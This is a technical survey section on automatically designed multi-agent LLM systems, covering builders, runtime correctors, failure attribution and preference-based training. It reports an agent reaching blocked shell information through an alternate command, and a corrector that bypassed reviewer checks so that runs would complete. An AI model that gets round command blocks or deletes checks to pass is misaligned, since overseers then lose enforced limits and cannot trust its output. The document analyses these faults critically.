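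Cai and colleagues ran both comparisons with newer models. Their mixed team averaged 70.4 on five benchmarks, compared with 69.8 for a team that used DeepSeek-V4-Pro in every role, and it cost 85.2% less to run. A single DeepSeek-V4-Pro agent with a tuned prompt averaged 68.3 at almost the same cost as the mixed team. Mixing models therefore made the team much cheaper, but its lead over one strong agent was only about two points. The mixed team was seven points ahead of the single agent on hard maths problems and nearly four behind on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark. These costs exclude the search that assigned models to roles.

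A pilot test in *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* points the same way. One model working through a workflow alone matched the performance of an AFlow-designed workflow that mixed GPT-4o mini with Claude 3.5 Haiku, and it cost less. The test covered only one mixed workflow, however, and the paper still describes better mixed systems as a promising direction.

### Building a complete agent

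The Confucius Code Agent, from researchers at Meta and Harvard, is an example of the wider job. It runs on a development kit with a standard loop that calls a model, turns its output into actions and carries them out. Extensions add abilities such as editing files, searching code and running shell commands. A meta-agent assembles these parts into new agents, and Wong and colleagues used it to build the Confucius Code Agent itself.

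1. A developer describes the agent in plain language. One example is an agent that sorts through failed builds, and another is an agent that restructures code but has read-only access to production settings.
2. The meta-agent produces a form for the details: the repositories, any limits on speed or safety, the extensions to attach, and the tasks for testing.
3. The user confirms the specification.
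4. The meta-agent writes the configuration and the prompts, then connects the extensions and the memory.
5. It runs the new agent on the test tasks and examines the outputs, logs and tool calls. It then changes prompts, extension settings or the code around a tool, and repeats the tests until the agent meets its targets.

The last step, which Wong and colleagues call a build-test-improve loop, most distinguishes this meta-agent from the MAS² implementer. In this step, the meta-agent looks for faults such as poor tool choice, incorrect file edits and weak recovery from compiler errors, most of which are hard to predict from a configuration file.

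One result of the loop is the error message that the Confucius Code Agent receives when a file edit fails. The agent edits a file by quoting the lines to be replaced, and the quotation must be exact. The meta-agent rewrote the message over repeated tests. The final version includes the closest match, its differences from the quotation, an explanation of the required format, and an instruction to keep using the editing tool instead of overwriting the file or turning to the command line. Wong and colleagues argue that correct tools often underperform because nobody has tuned the prompts and error handling around them.

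Wong and colleagues measured the effect on 100 tasks from SWE-Bench-Pro, a benchmark of realistic software problems. With Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the agent solved 44% of the tasks using basic file editing and shell commands, and 51% using the tools that the meta-agent had refined. The gain is useful, but it doesn't show how the meta-agent compares with an engineer who spends the same effort on the tools. They describe the tasks that guided the refinement only as "production-grade", so it is hard to judge how closely those tasks resembled the benchmark.

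### Faults in the assembled system

Neither Wang and colleagues nor Wong and colleagues count how often their implementers make mistakes, but their examples show where to look.

Model descriptions go out of date. The catalogue in the MAS² implementer's prompt describes GPT-4o as OpenAI's flagship, although the same paper uses GPT-5 mini. It lists four models where the experiments used five, and the missing one, Qwen3-14B, appears in the HumanEval workflow. Some descriptions also conflict with the paper's own measurements. The catalogue describes GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B as strong in advanced mathematics, but they scored 56.5% and 55.3% on MATH, well below QwQ-32B at 65.6%, whose entry doesn't mention mathematics. Training the implementer on scored runs may correct for this with familiar models, and an untrained Qwen3-8B did perform worse in that role. For a new model, the implementer has little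 information beyond the description. Measured scores would be more useful than written descriptions if they came from similar tasks. Even similar tasks can give very different scores, though. QwQ-32B scored 82.2% on MBPP and 51.8% on HumanEval, and both are sets of short Python problems.

Excessive tool permissions are harder to notice. The form may specify read-only access to production settings, but if the meta-agent gives the agent a file reader and an unrestricted shell, the agent can change those settings through the shell. The loop will probably find missing permissions because they make the agent fail its tests, but an agent with too many permissions passes. The tests therefore need to include forbidden actions and check that the system blocks them. The risk is greater because the loop can change extension settings after the user has confirmed the specification, and Wong and colleagues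 describe no second confirmation.

A written instruction is also weaker than an enforced limit. The error message about file edits is only an instruction not to use the command line. The Confucius software does check shell commands before running them, and in one printed run it rejected a command that began by changing directory. The agent then got the same information with a different command. This was harmless, but it shows that blocking one command doesn't necessarily prevent an agent from getting the same result with another.

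Parts that work alone can still have mismatched interfaces. The MAS² generator's prompt lists an operator called "Reviewer", but the finished workflows call "Review". The prompt also describes the selecting operator as generating its own candidates, while the workflows pass it a list. The implementer can't correct a wrong operator name because it must keep all operator names unchanged.

The choice of model can cause a mismatch too. In one MAS² program, the code expected a review with two named fields, but the model returned an empty object and the program crashed. A short trial of each model in its slot might have caught this before the run, but the MAS² implementer doesn't run any. The Confucius kit removes one source of such errors by accepting two output formats, built-in tool calls and tagged text, and converting both into the same kind of action.

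## Repairing the system while it runs: the corrector

Some faults appear only when the target system runs, and the corrector's job is to repair them. In MAS², the corrector is the only designing agent that gets information about what happened when a design ran, although it gets less than its description suggests.

### When the corrector acts and what it may change

A trigger function decides when the MAS² corrector steps in:

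```
A(s) = 1   if  C(s) > θ  or  O(s) = Failure
A(s) = 0   otherwise
```

Here s is the state of the run, C(s) is what the run has used so far (tokens or steps, for example), and θ is a budget. O(s) is the outcome of the current operation. It counts as a failure only when something visibly breaks, such as when a search engine fails or code raises an error. Neither condition depends on whether the answer is right.

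Wang and colleagues give no value for θ, and both repairs they show followed crashes, so it's hard to tell how the budget condition works in practice. Going over budget isn't always a fault, since a hard question may need more work.

Once triggered, the corrector produces a new version of the system from the current version and the state of the run:

```
M_(t+1) ~ π_rec( · | M_t, s_t )
```

According to Wang and colleagues, the changes range from small ones, such as rewording an agent's prompt, to "global architectural changes". The prompt they print for the corrector is much narrower. It contains a guide to the permitted operators, the broken program and the error log, but no slot for the user's question, the agents' intermediate answers or the amount spent. The corrector must return the whole program, but it may change only the lines in the `run_workflow` method needed to resolve the error.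 It may not change the method that creates the agents.

Under these rules the corrector can reword an instruction, reorder steps, add a condition or skip an agent. It can't add an agent or give one a different model, because the program creates the agents and sets their models outside the method it can edit. Wang and colleagues may have used a broader prompt elsewhere, but neither printed repair changes anything outside that method.

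They also write that the system then resumes from the state where it stopped, but the printed code makes this doubtful. The program keeps the agents' answers in ordinary Python variables, which are lost when the method crashes, and the corrector returns a fresh copy of the program without them. Unless other software that the paper doesn't describe saves those answers, the new copy has to start from the first line. In the coding example, it would call the code writer three more times before reaching the selector again.

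A restart also makes the repair harder to judge. Language models often give different outputs on different runs, so the second run may succeed because the selector happened to answer properly and not because of the corrector's change.

### Two published repairs

The first repair is the doubtful fallback in the coding example, which the corrector added after the selector returned an empty string. A simplified version of the repaired program follows.

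```
best = selector(attempts)      # the crash happened inside this call
if best is empty:              # the corrector's new lines
    best = attempts[0]
result = tester(best)
```

A second crash would skip the fallback, so a working repair has to catch the error around the call itself:

```
try:
    best = selector(attempts)
except KeyError:
    best = attempts[0]
result = tester(best)
```

The corrector was allowed to write this version, and the error log contained the information it needed.

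Making the program use all three of its code writers would also take only a small change to the same method. But the idle writers didn't cause the crash, and the prompt allows only changes that resolve the error, so the corrector followed its instructions by leaving them idle.

The second repair was to a program in which two agents analyse a problem, a programmer turns each analysis into a solution, and two reviewers check the solutions. The program crashed when a review came back as an empty object. The corrector rewrote it to bypass both reviewers so that the run could finish.

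Wang and colleagues call this a "smart rectification strategy". It does let the program finish, but the log records only one failed review, and the program may well have crashed before the second reviewer ran. The corrector could have retried the review, or kept the unreviewed solution only when the review failed. Giving the reviewer a better model might have been the most natural repair, but the prompt forbids it.

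The reviewers were there to catch wrong solutions, and without them the repaired program will finish even when a solution is wrong. If a repair counts as successful whenever the run completes, it can make the system worse, because deleting a check is one of the easiest ways to stop the check from failing. In MAS² this affects only one question, since each question gets its own design. A system that reuses its designs would lose the check for every later question as well, unless its rules protected checks from removal.

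The corrector seems to help overall, since scores on MBPP and MATH fell when Wang and colleagues removed it. But they didn't compare it with rerunning the crashed program unchanged, so chance may account for some of the benefit.

### Faults that never trigger a repair

*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that an agent can fail silently and produce a wrong answer, whereas a traditional program throws an exception at the point of failure. The MAS² trigger misses such silent failures unless they also exhaust the budget.

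The MAS² design for BrowseComp+ contains a good example. When it asks a model whether the evidence is sufficient, it decides whether to search again by looking for certain words in the reply:

```
if "yes" in reply or "sufficient" in reply or "stop" in reply:
    stop searching
```

Because the word "insufficient" contains "sufficient", the program stops searching when the model replies that the evidence is insufficient, and writes an answer from the evidence it has. Nothing crashes, and the run costs less than a correct one would, so neither of the trigger's conditions is met. Wang and colleagues present this program as a representative design and don't mention the bug.

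A corrector that reads the agents' outputs has a better chance of noticing silent failures. *AgentDropoutV2* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) intercepts outputs as they pass between agents. In a scheme called "rectify-or-reject", a corrector with access to retrieved material tries to fix each faulty output, over several attempts if necessary. This can stop a false statement from spreading to other agents. However, it corrects the messages but not the program, so it wouldn't repair the faulty word search above.

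### Checking before and during the run

Andy Xu and Yu-Wing Tai's *Meta-Agent* checks the agents before the run starts, then checks each agent's output during the run. It builds a target system in five steps.

1. A model turns the task description into a list of goals and constraints, with example problems that it finds by web search.
2. A planner divides the work among agents and records which agents depend on which others. Each agent gets a role, tools, a contract for its inputs and outputs, and criteria for checking its work.
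3. A research step searches the web for material that the agents will need.
4. A code generator writes each agent as a Python module.
5. A verifier checks that the module is well formed and starts without errors. A model then simulates the agent on sample inputs and compares the results with the contract.

When a check fails, the work goes back to the step responsible. If the code doesn't follow its specification, the generator rewrites it using the verifier's feedback. Missing knowledge leads to new research, and a faulty contract goes back to the planner. Each agent gets up to three rounds of checking.

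During the run, a coordinator starts each agent once the agents it depends on have finished. A verifier checks every output against the criteria before any other agent receives it. When an output fails, the system classifies the error as local, upstream or structural, and the class determines the repair.

Xu and Tai illustrate this with a function that should return true if any two numbers in a list are closer together than a threshold. Suppose the code uses "less than or equal to" where it should use "less than".

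| Error | What happened | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Local | The analyst noted the strict comparison, but the code writer ignored it | Run the code writer again with feedback |
| Upstream | The analyst never noted the strict comparison | Run the analyst again, then the code writer |
| Structural | No agent in the current design could plausibly resolve the problem | Redesign the affected part of the system |

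The same wrong symbol needs a different repair depending on where it came from, and the most contained errors get the repair that takes the least work. Under these rules, the empty review in MAS² would probably count as a local error, so the system would rerun the reviewer before trying anything more drastic.

The verifier's judgement can be wrong too. Xu and Tai give sorting the list as an example of an incompatible plan for this function, but sorting the numbers and comparing neighbours solves the problem, and for long lists it's faster than comparing every pair.

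It's also unclear whether the construction check always blocks a bad agent. In an example for competition maths, the verifier rejected the problem-classifying agent in all three rounds, mainly because its prompt also told it to solve the problems. Xu and Tai cite this as evidence that the verifier can detect confused roles. But their example of the finished system includes a working classifier, and they don't explain whether it's a corrected version or the rejected one, accepted when the rounds ran out.

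They tested the system on six benchmarks with GPT-4o mini and compared it with AFlow, the strongest of the earlier methods in their table.

| Benchmark | Meta-Agent | AFlow | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 82.7 | 80.6 | +2.1 |
| HumanEval (code) | 96.0 | 94.7 | +1.3 |
| HotpotQA (multi-step questions) | 69.5 | 73.5 | −4.0 |
| MBPP (code) | 84.6 | 83.4 | +1.2 |
| GSM8K (grade-school maths) | 93.7 | 93.5 | +0.2 |
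| MATH (competition maths) | 69.6 | 56.2 | +13.4 |
| Average | 82.7 | 80.3 | +2.4 |

Almost all of the lead comes from MATH. On the other five benchmarks, Meta-Agent averages 85.3 and AFlow 85.1. The Meta-Agent scores come from single runs, and Xu and Tai took the AFlow scores from the AFlow paper instead of rerunning the method.

Web search also complicates the comparison, because some of the gains, including the large one on MATH, could come from looking up answers. Xu and Tai don't report whether any search returned answers to test questions. In the printed coding example, the search for sample problems returned the same function that they later use to demonstrate the finished system, along with another problem from HumanEval's code repository. In the maths example, the planner gave web search to two of the four agents, even though the task description forbids tools.

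The evidence for the construction check is somewhat better. Removing it lowered the DROP score from 82.7 to 75.6, a larger decline than removing any other part of the construction phase caused. That is also below the 78.5 scored by a single chain-of-thought call. Xu and Tai didn't test removing the checks during the run or the three-way classification of errors. Both seem sensible, but the results don't show how much either contributes.

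### Finding the step that caused a failure

Classifying an error as local or upstream requires working out where it began, a problem that researchers call failure attribution. They define the target in more than one way. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LongRCA Bench*, look for the earliest step that introduced a decisive error which nobody later repaired. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) instead defines the failure step as the first one after which every possible continuation fails:

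```
t* = min { t : every feasible continuation after step t fails }
```

A travel-planning run from LongRCA Bench shows the difference. At step 73, an agent recorded a hotel's nightly price as the total for two nights. Later checks corrected the budget for food and activities but not the hotel price, and the plan failed. The decisive error is at step 73, but the failure became inevitable only later, because any of the checks could still have caught the error. A corrector has to fix the decisive error before the failure becomes inevitable.

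Three teams published measurements in the second half of 2026. Zhang, Feng and colleagues collected 1,140 failed runs with naturally occurring errors. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) prompted a range of models to find the faulty step in runs from an earlier benchmark, Who&When. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small ranking model that compares the steps of a run by their words and character strings. The table gives the best result for naming the exact step.

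| Failed runs | Average steps | Best exact-step accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, short runs | 9 | 52.4%, GPT-5.6 Terra | Zheng and colleagues |
| Who&When, long runs | 29 | 39.3%, Claude Opus 4.8 | Zheng and colleagues |
| LongRCA Bench | 156 | 24.1%, a purpose-built method with DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Zhang, Feng and colleagues |
| Who&When Pro, planted errors | 6 | 90.9%, RecordRoute | Duan and colleagues |
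| TraceElephant, natural errors | 27 | 27.1%, RecordRoute | Duan and colleagues |
| CatchBench, natural errors | 9 | 37.5%, RecordRoute | Duan and colleagues |

The only high score is for errors that researchers planted in short runs, where random guessing already finds the right step about 31% of the time. On natural errors, even the best methods usually name the wrong step. Accuracy is lower on longer runs, but the benchmarks also differ in their tasks and what counts as a step, so length may not be the only reason. The long-run scores from Who&When are also imprecise, because they change in increments of 3.6 points, which implies a test of only 28 runs.

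Like Meta-Agent, the method in LongRCA Bench distinguishes local errors from upstream ones. It selects suspicious steps from summaries of the log, then compares each with the instructions the agent had received to separate new mistakes from inherited ones. Its exact-step accuracy was 24.1%, compared with 13.2% for the best earlier method. It correctly identified the responsible role in 51.1% of runs, compared with the 40.3% that would come from always choosing the role most often at fault for each source of tasks.

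Meta-Agent's task may be easier because it checks each output as it appears instead of searching a finished log of 156 steps. But Xu and Tai don't report how often it classifies errors correctly.

Attribution is even harder when the system's design is new. When Duan and colleagues tested RecordRoute on agent frameworks it hadn't seen in training, it found the right step in 49.0% of the runs with planted errors, about the same as always blaming the last step (49.4%). This result is probably more relevant than the 90.9% to a designing team that builds a new system for every question, because its corrector would keep encountering unfamiliar structures.

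Small models also do badly when they are prompted without further training. The MAS² corrector is built on Qwen3-8B. Zheng and colleagues tested a model of similar size, Qwen2.5 7B, and in their main prompting test it identified the right step in 12.7% of the short runs and none of the long ones. The comparison is a little unfair to the MAS² corrector, which has further training for its job and an error log that often points to the failing line. But that log exists only when the program crashes, so a corrector for silent failures would have to work without it.

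The small model's internal activations contained more information than its answers. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on them, and it found the right step in 47.6% of the short runs and 28.6% of the long ones. The classifier learned from labelled failures while the prompted model did not, so the training may explain some of the gap. Still, the result suggests that extracting this information better could help even without a larger model.

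People often disagree about the faulty step too. In LongRCA Bench, two annotators who reviewed the same run chose the same step 40.3% of the time and steps more than 20 apart 38.1% of the time. Experts later settled the disagreements and dropped the unclear cases, but the low agreement suggests that many failures have no single obvious cause.

One explanation, from *DoVer* (2026), is that several different changes can each rescue the same failed task. The paper also criticises the usual practice of reading a log and naming a cause without testing the diagnosis. Its method instead tests a suspected cause by intervening in the system. This suits a corrector, which needs a change that works more than it needs the true cause. But the method needs an evaluator that can recognise a correct answer. If the only test is whether the run finishes, removing both reviewers from the MAS² program passes.

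## Training the team from results

The designing team can learn very little from a finished run, which shows only whether the answer was right and how much the run cost. If the answer was wrong, the generator may have chosen a poor structure, the implementer may have put a weak model in an important slot, or the corrector may have made a bad repair. All three may also have done well, and a model in the target system may have made a mistake.

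Credit assignment is the problem of dividing credit for a shared result among the agents that produced it. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, notes that in these systems credit must also be assigned to the decision whether to create an agent, and it lists little work on this. MAS² assigns credit by trying several alternatives at each decision and comparing their results.

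### Collaborative Tree Optimization

Wang and colleagues call their training method Collaborative Tree Optimization. For each training question, it builds a tree of runs.

1. The generator writes four templates for the question.
2. The implementer fills in each template twice, which makes eight runnable systems.
3. The systems run. If the corrector steps in, its repairs can add further branches.
4. Each finished run receives a reward that depends on success and cost.
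5. Each decision in the tree receives a value, which is the average reward of the runs that passed through it.
6. Alternatives at the same point form pairs, and the one with the higher value wins. Each agent trains on the pairs from its own decisions.

The reward for a run τ is

```
R(τ) = 1[success] · 1 / C_norm(τ)
C_norm(τ) = C(τ) / (mean cost of the runs)
```

Here 1[success] is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it failed, and C(τ) is the run's cost in API fees. A successful run scores 1 at the average cost and 2 at half the average cost. A failed run scores 0 regardless of its cost.

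The value of a decision v is

```
V(v) = (1 / |T(v)|) · Σ R(τ),   summed over the runs τ in T(v)
```

where T(v) is the set of runs that passed through v and |T(v)| is their number.

Take a small tree with two templates and two runs of each. The four runs cost 2 on average.

| Template | Run | Cost | Result | Reward | Value of the template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | Success | 2 | 1.5 |
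| A | 2 | 2 | Success | 1 | 1.5 |
| B | 1 | 3 | Failure | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 2 | 2 | Success | 1 | 0.5 |

Template A beats template B by 1.5 − 0.5 = 1. This difference, ΔV, is the preference strength, which determines how much the generator learns from the pair. The implementer gets a pair from each template, also with a strength of 1. Under template A, both model assignments succeeded and one cost half as much as the other, while under template B only one succeeded. So in this tree, halving the cost counts as much as turning a failure into a success.

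Training minimises the following loss:

```
L = − average of  ΔV · log σ( β · log[ π(a_win | c) / π_ref(a_win | c) ]
                            − β · log[ π(a_lose | c) / π_ref(a_lose | c) ] )
```

The average is over all of an agent's pairs. The context c is the agent's input, such as the question, and a_win and a_lose are the better and worse outputs. π(a | c) is the probability that the model in training outputs a given c, and π_ref is the same probability for the model before this training. The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how sharply the loss changes as the model moves away from its starting point. The loss falls when the model makes a_win more likely and a_lose less likely than they were before training.

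Without ΔV, this is the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard way to train a model on pairs of better and worse outputs. At the start of training, the two models are identical and both logarithms are zero, so a pair with a strength of 1 gets exactly twice the weight in the update as a pair with a strength of 0.5.

Wang and colleagues train the three Qwen3-8B agents separately, making two passes over the agents' data. They use LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. They set the rank to 8, so the correction to a 4,096-by-4,096 weight matrix has about 66,000 trainable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in full training.

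### What the tree can teach

The four templates for each question form six pairs, so the generator gets up to six lessons per question. The two assignments under each template form one pair, so the implementer gets up to four. The corrector learns only when two repairs of the same system led to different values. Wang and colleagues don't report how many repairs they sampled or how many training questions they used.

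The team learns less from questions that are very hard or very easy for it. If all eight runs fail, every reward is zero and there are no pairs. If all eight succeed, the runs differ only in cost, so the team learns only to spend less.

Luck is a bigger problem, because each assignment runs only once unless a repair adds a branch. A system that succeeds 90% of the time will fail at least once in two runs 19% of the time, and an unlucky failure produces a large ΔV, which gives it a lot of weight in the loss. The generator's training data also depends on an implementer that hasn't been trained yet. A good template scores badly if the implementer fills it in badly both times, and because the method collects its data before training, the score stays the same after the implementer improves.

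Ben-Gal and Tong (2026) prove, in *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs*, that giving every agent the shared reward pushes the team in the right direction on average, but that randomness in the other agents' behaviour adds noise to each agent's update. A signal that isolates an agent's own contribution can help only by reducing this noise. In their training runs with nine agents, such a signal sped up learning and allowed twice the learning rate.

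*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) isolates one agent's contribution by examining how the team's result would change without it while the other agents stay fixed. SHARP, a method covered in the survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), samples different groups of agents and estimates what each member adds. It combines this estimate with the shared reward and a score for tool use.

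Removal is harder to use with a designing team, because without a generator there is no system to run. The tree in MAS² instead replaces one decision with another. This gives a clean comparison for the implementer, since both model assignments fill the same template, but a rougher one for the generator, because each template comes with its own model assignments.

### What a cost-sensitive reward favours

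Dividing by cost has a large effect on which designs win. The following figures are hypothetical and don't come from Wang and colleagues. Suppose the mean cost is 2.5. One design costs 2 and succeeds 90% of the time. Adding a reviewer raises the cost to 3 and the success rate to 95%. The average rewards are

```
without the reviewer:  0.90 × 2.5 / 2 = 1.125
with the reviewer:     0.95 × 2.5 / 3 ≈ 0.79
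```

Adding the reviewer halves the number of wrong answers but lowers the reward by 30%. Because the reviewer raises the cost by half, it would also have to raise the success rate by half to keep the reward the same. That is possible only if the design without a reviewer succeeds at most two-thirds of the time, and here it succeeds 90% of the time. A design that costs 1 and is right half the time would get a reward of 1.25, which is higher than the reward for either of these designs.

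The reward amounts to success per unit of cost. Maximising it minimises the expected cost of getting one correct answer, which is a sensible goal when wrong answers are easy to spot and harmless to retry, as with code that has good tests. It is a poor goal when the user can't tell that an answer is wrong. Subtracting the cost from the value of a correct answer would avoid this problem. If a correct answer is worth 100, the design without the reviewer scores 90 − 2 = 88 on average, and the design with it scores 95 − 3 = 92.

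The bias hasn't eliminated reviewers from MAS², since three of the five designs printed in the paper include one. Perhaps all four sampled templates often contained a reviewer, so there was no template without one for training to reinforce. The same reward applies to the corrector, so when both repairs succeed, one that bypasses a reviewer gets a higher reward than one that keeps it.

### Examples, preferences and reinforcement learning

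Other projects train a single designer and differ mainly in what the designer learns from. *MAS-GPT* uses supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce good examples. *ScoreFlow* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses scored comparisons between designs. *FlowReasoner* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) starts with examples and continues with online reinforcement learning, in which the designer produces new designs during training and learns from their results.

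*Weak-for-Strong* (Nie, Feng and colleagues, 2025) trains a small designer model to write workflows for stronger models. The MAS² paper describes this training as online too, but Nie and colleagues collected their runs beforehand because running workflows during training is expensive.

| Project | Designer | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| MAS-GPT | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 11,442 pairs of a question and a system |
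| ScoreFlow | Llama 3.1 8B | 8 workflows per question, in each of 3 rounds |
| Weak-for-Strong | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 212 sequences of one or two design attempts |
| FlowReasoner | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 7B and 14B | About 1,400 examples, then new attempts during training |

To build its training examples, MAS-GPT tested more than 40 base designs on its training questions, grouped similar questions, and gave each group the design that answered most of them correctly. A language model then adapted the design to each question and explained why it fitted. The adapted version replaced the original only if it scored at least as well.

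The grouping mattered most for mathematics. When each question instead got a random design from those that had answered it correctly, the score on MATH fell from 68.7% to 60.3%. Many designs can solve the same question, so random choices give the designer no consistent pattern to learn. Without training, the same 32-billion-parameter model couldn't produce effective systems.

Examples of success don't show a designer what to avoid. The best evidence of how much this matters is in ScoreFlow, where Wang, Yang and colleagues compared several training methods within the same pipeline. Training the designer to copy the better designs gave an average of 81.1% over six benchmarks. Ordinary DPO, which also uses the worse designs, gave 83.2%, and their own version, which also takes account of how much the designs' scores differ, gave 85.3%.

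ScoreFlow picks training pairs in proportion to the cube of their score difference, so a pair that scored 1 and 0 comes up 27 times as often as a pair that differs by a third. It also scales the two halves of the loss by the scores. Its results indirectly support the ΔV weighting in MAS², which Wang and colleagues didn't test separately. But ScoreFlow averages solve rates over three runs, so its large score differences are less likely to be due to chance. The paper's headline gain of 8.2% matches ScoreFlow's lead over the average of the eight earlier methods. Its lead over the best of them, AFlow, was 4.7 points.

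Weak-for-Strong rewards the designer for improving on its earlier workflows. The designer writes a workflow, sees its validation accuracy and some of its mistakes, and tries again. An attempt earns 1 if it beats every earlier workflow, 0.5 if it beats only the previous one, and 0 otherwise. Training then teaches the designer to imitate its attempts, weighting each by exp(r/0.4), where r is the reward, so an attempt that earns 1 counts about 12 times as much as one that earns 0.

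The training took one GPU hour and raised the average on seven benchmarks from 69.1 to 74.3. Nearly half of the improvement came from GSM-Hard, a set of maths problems with large numbers. Imitating the same data without the weights lowered the average to 67.7, mainly because the MBPP score collapsed.

FlowReasoner's online stage uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The designer makes several attempts at the same question, and each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation:

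```
advantage of attempt i = (R_i − mean(R)) / std(R)
```

If two of five attempts earn 1 and the rest earn 0, the successes get an advantage of about +1.22 and the failures about −0.82. Training then makes the designer more likely to produce the outputs with a positive advantage. Gao and colleagues reward the pass rate on code tests along with the complexity and diversity of the workflow.

Most of the benefit came before reinforcement learning, which raised the 7B designer's average from 78.9% to 80.5% and the 14B designer's from 81.5% to 81.9%. The 14B designer trained only on examples did better than the 7B designer trained with both methods.

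FlowReasoner's five-point lead over MaAS, the best earlier method in its comparison, also calls for some caution. Gao and colleagues used o1-mini to run the designs. When GPT-4o mini ran them instead, the 14B designer scored slightly below the figures for MaAS on all three benchmarks. FlowReasoner also refines each design over ten rounds, and the published formula for choosing among the versions compares each result with the correct answer, which a user normally wouldn't have.

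### Training the workers as well

All of these projects train the designer and leave the models that do the task unchanged. *MetaAgent-X*, from May 2026, trains both, using one Qwen3 model to design the system and act as its agents. After learning from about 11,000 examples, the model writes four designs for each question and runs each design four times. Training credits each design with the average result of its runs and each run with its own result. Averaging over repeated runs makes a design's score depend less on luck, which was a problem in the MAS² tree.

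With eight designs and one run of each, the score fell from 40.0% to 33.3% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, and from 33.3% to 30.0% on the 2025 AIME. This is weak evidence that repeating runs helps, because each benchmark has only 30 problems and the scores differ by about two problems in 2024 and one in 2025. The better arrangement also used twice as many runs.

The comparison of what to train is more informative. The table shows the 8B model's averages on three maths and three code benchmarks.

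| Training after the examples | Maths | Code |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.3% | 27.0% |
| Designer only | 38.6% | 27.5% |
| Worker agents only | 39.6% | 30.7% |
| Both at once | 36.7% | 25.2% |
| Both, in alternating stages | 44.8% | 32.0% |

Training only the designer, as MAS² does with its three agents, raised the score by about a point. Training both roles at once eventually made the model repeat meaningless tokens. Each role's results depend on the other, so neither has a stable target when both are changing. Alternating between them every 30 training steps avoided this.

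The result may not carry over to MAS², whose workers include much stronger models with less to gain from training. In MetaAgent-X, one shared model for designing and working also solved two more problems on each AIME set than separate models did. Wang and colleagues didn't test a shared model for the three MAS² agents.

### When an untrained model is simpler

One reason to train a designer is that small untrained models often do the job poorly. Gao and colleagues found that open models often wrote faulty workflows when given only instructions, while commercial models did better. Nie and colleagues found that their trained 7B designer beat an untrained GPT-4o on two sets of maths problems. But GPT-4o dates from 2024, and none of these projects compares a trained small designer with a frontier model from late 2026. Current models have far less trouble writing a short, valid Python program from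 a list of operators.

The savings from training a designer also depend on how many designs are needed. If one workflow will serve a whole domain, the designer costs little. In Nie and colleagues' measurements on HumanEval, using GPT-4o as the designer cost $0.60 for an entire AFlow search, too little to justify training a replacement. They list their own designer's cost as zero only because they ran it on their own hardware. A small trained model can save much more in a system that writes a new design for every question, because the designer's cost recurs each time.

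Training also requires many questions with answers that a program can check, and what the agents learn goes out of date. A change in API prices alters the rewards that the MAS² agents learned from, and a new operator may require new training runs. With an untrained model, a developer can edit the prompt instead.

A frontier model with no extra training is therefore the simpler choice when a project needs only a few designs, when its tools change often, or when it has no large set of checkable questions. FlowReasoner and MetaAgent-X both took their first training examples from a larger model, so a developer who starts with a frontier model can save its designs and their scores, then use them to train a smaller designer if the volume of work later justifies one.

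## Dividing the decisions among the agents

Training can improve a team of design agents, but that doesn't show the work needs a team. One capable model could choose the structure, assign the models and repair the program without handing anything to another agent. MAS² is the natural place to look for evidence that separate roles help, because it has three and gets good results.

### The results of MAS²

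Wang and colleagues tested MAS² three times on each of seven benchmarks. The three designing agents were trained copies of Qwen3-8B, and the systems they built could use GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, QwQ-32B, Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-14B. Wang and colleagues ran the rival agent systems with QwQ-32B and with GPT-4o, and reported the average of the two.

| Benchmark | Average of the five single models | Best rival agent system | MAS² | Lead over the rival |
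|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 65.5 | ScoreFlow, 86.0 | 89.3 | +3.3 |
| Bamboogle | 36.2 | ScoreFlow, 64.8 | 67.2 | +2.4 |
| Natural Questions | 63.6 | ScoreFlow, 76.4 | 79.1 | +2.7 |
| BrowseComp+ | 9.5 | DyLAN, 15.8 | 19.7 | +3.9 |
| HumanEval | 77.4 | ScoreFlow, 95.9 | 97.0 | +1.1 |
| MBPP | 63.7 | ScoreFlow, 84.7 | 85.1 | +0.4 |
| MATH | 58.0 | MaAS, 70.1 | 71.3 | +1.2 |

MAS² came first on every benchmark, by about two points on average. That lead is respectable but far smaller than the gains of "up to 19.6%" over state-of-the-art multi-agent systems that Wang and colleagues claim in the abstract published at ICLR 2026. The only match in the results table is the HumanEval gap between MAS² (97.0) and the average single model (77.4). On that benchmark, MAS² led ScoreFlow, the best rival agent system, by 1.1 points, or about two problems out of 164.

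The paper's introduction gives a lower figure of 9.3%, which matches the lead over ScoreFlow on BrowseComp+. But DyLAN, a hand-built system, beat ScoreFlow there, and GPT-4o with a chain-of-thought prompt scored slightly higher still, at 16.1%. The averaging also lowers the rivals' scores on this benchmark, because half of each score comes from runs with QwQ-32B, which scored only 2.8% alone.

The cost results are more impressive. On Bamboogle, MAS² beat a vote over several GPT-4o answers by 12.8 points at less than 4% of the cost. On Natural Questions, it cost about as much as ScoreFlow and scored 2.7 points higher.

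None of this shows whether three designers are better than one, although Wang and colleagues did test the roles separately. Using an untrained Qwen3-8B as the generator lowered the MBPP score from 85.2% to 79.0%, and using an untrained implementer lowered it to 80.4%. Both experiments measure the value of training, because three agents still shared the work. Removing the corrector lowered the score by 3.5 points on MBPP and 6.6 on MATH, so repairs help, but the generator might have made the same repairs if given the error log.

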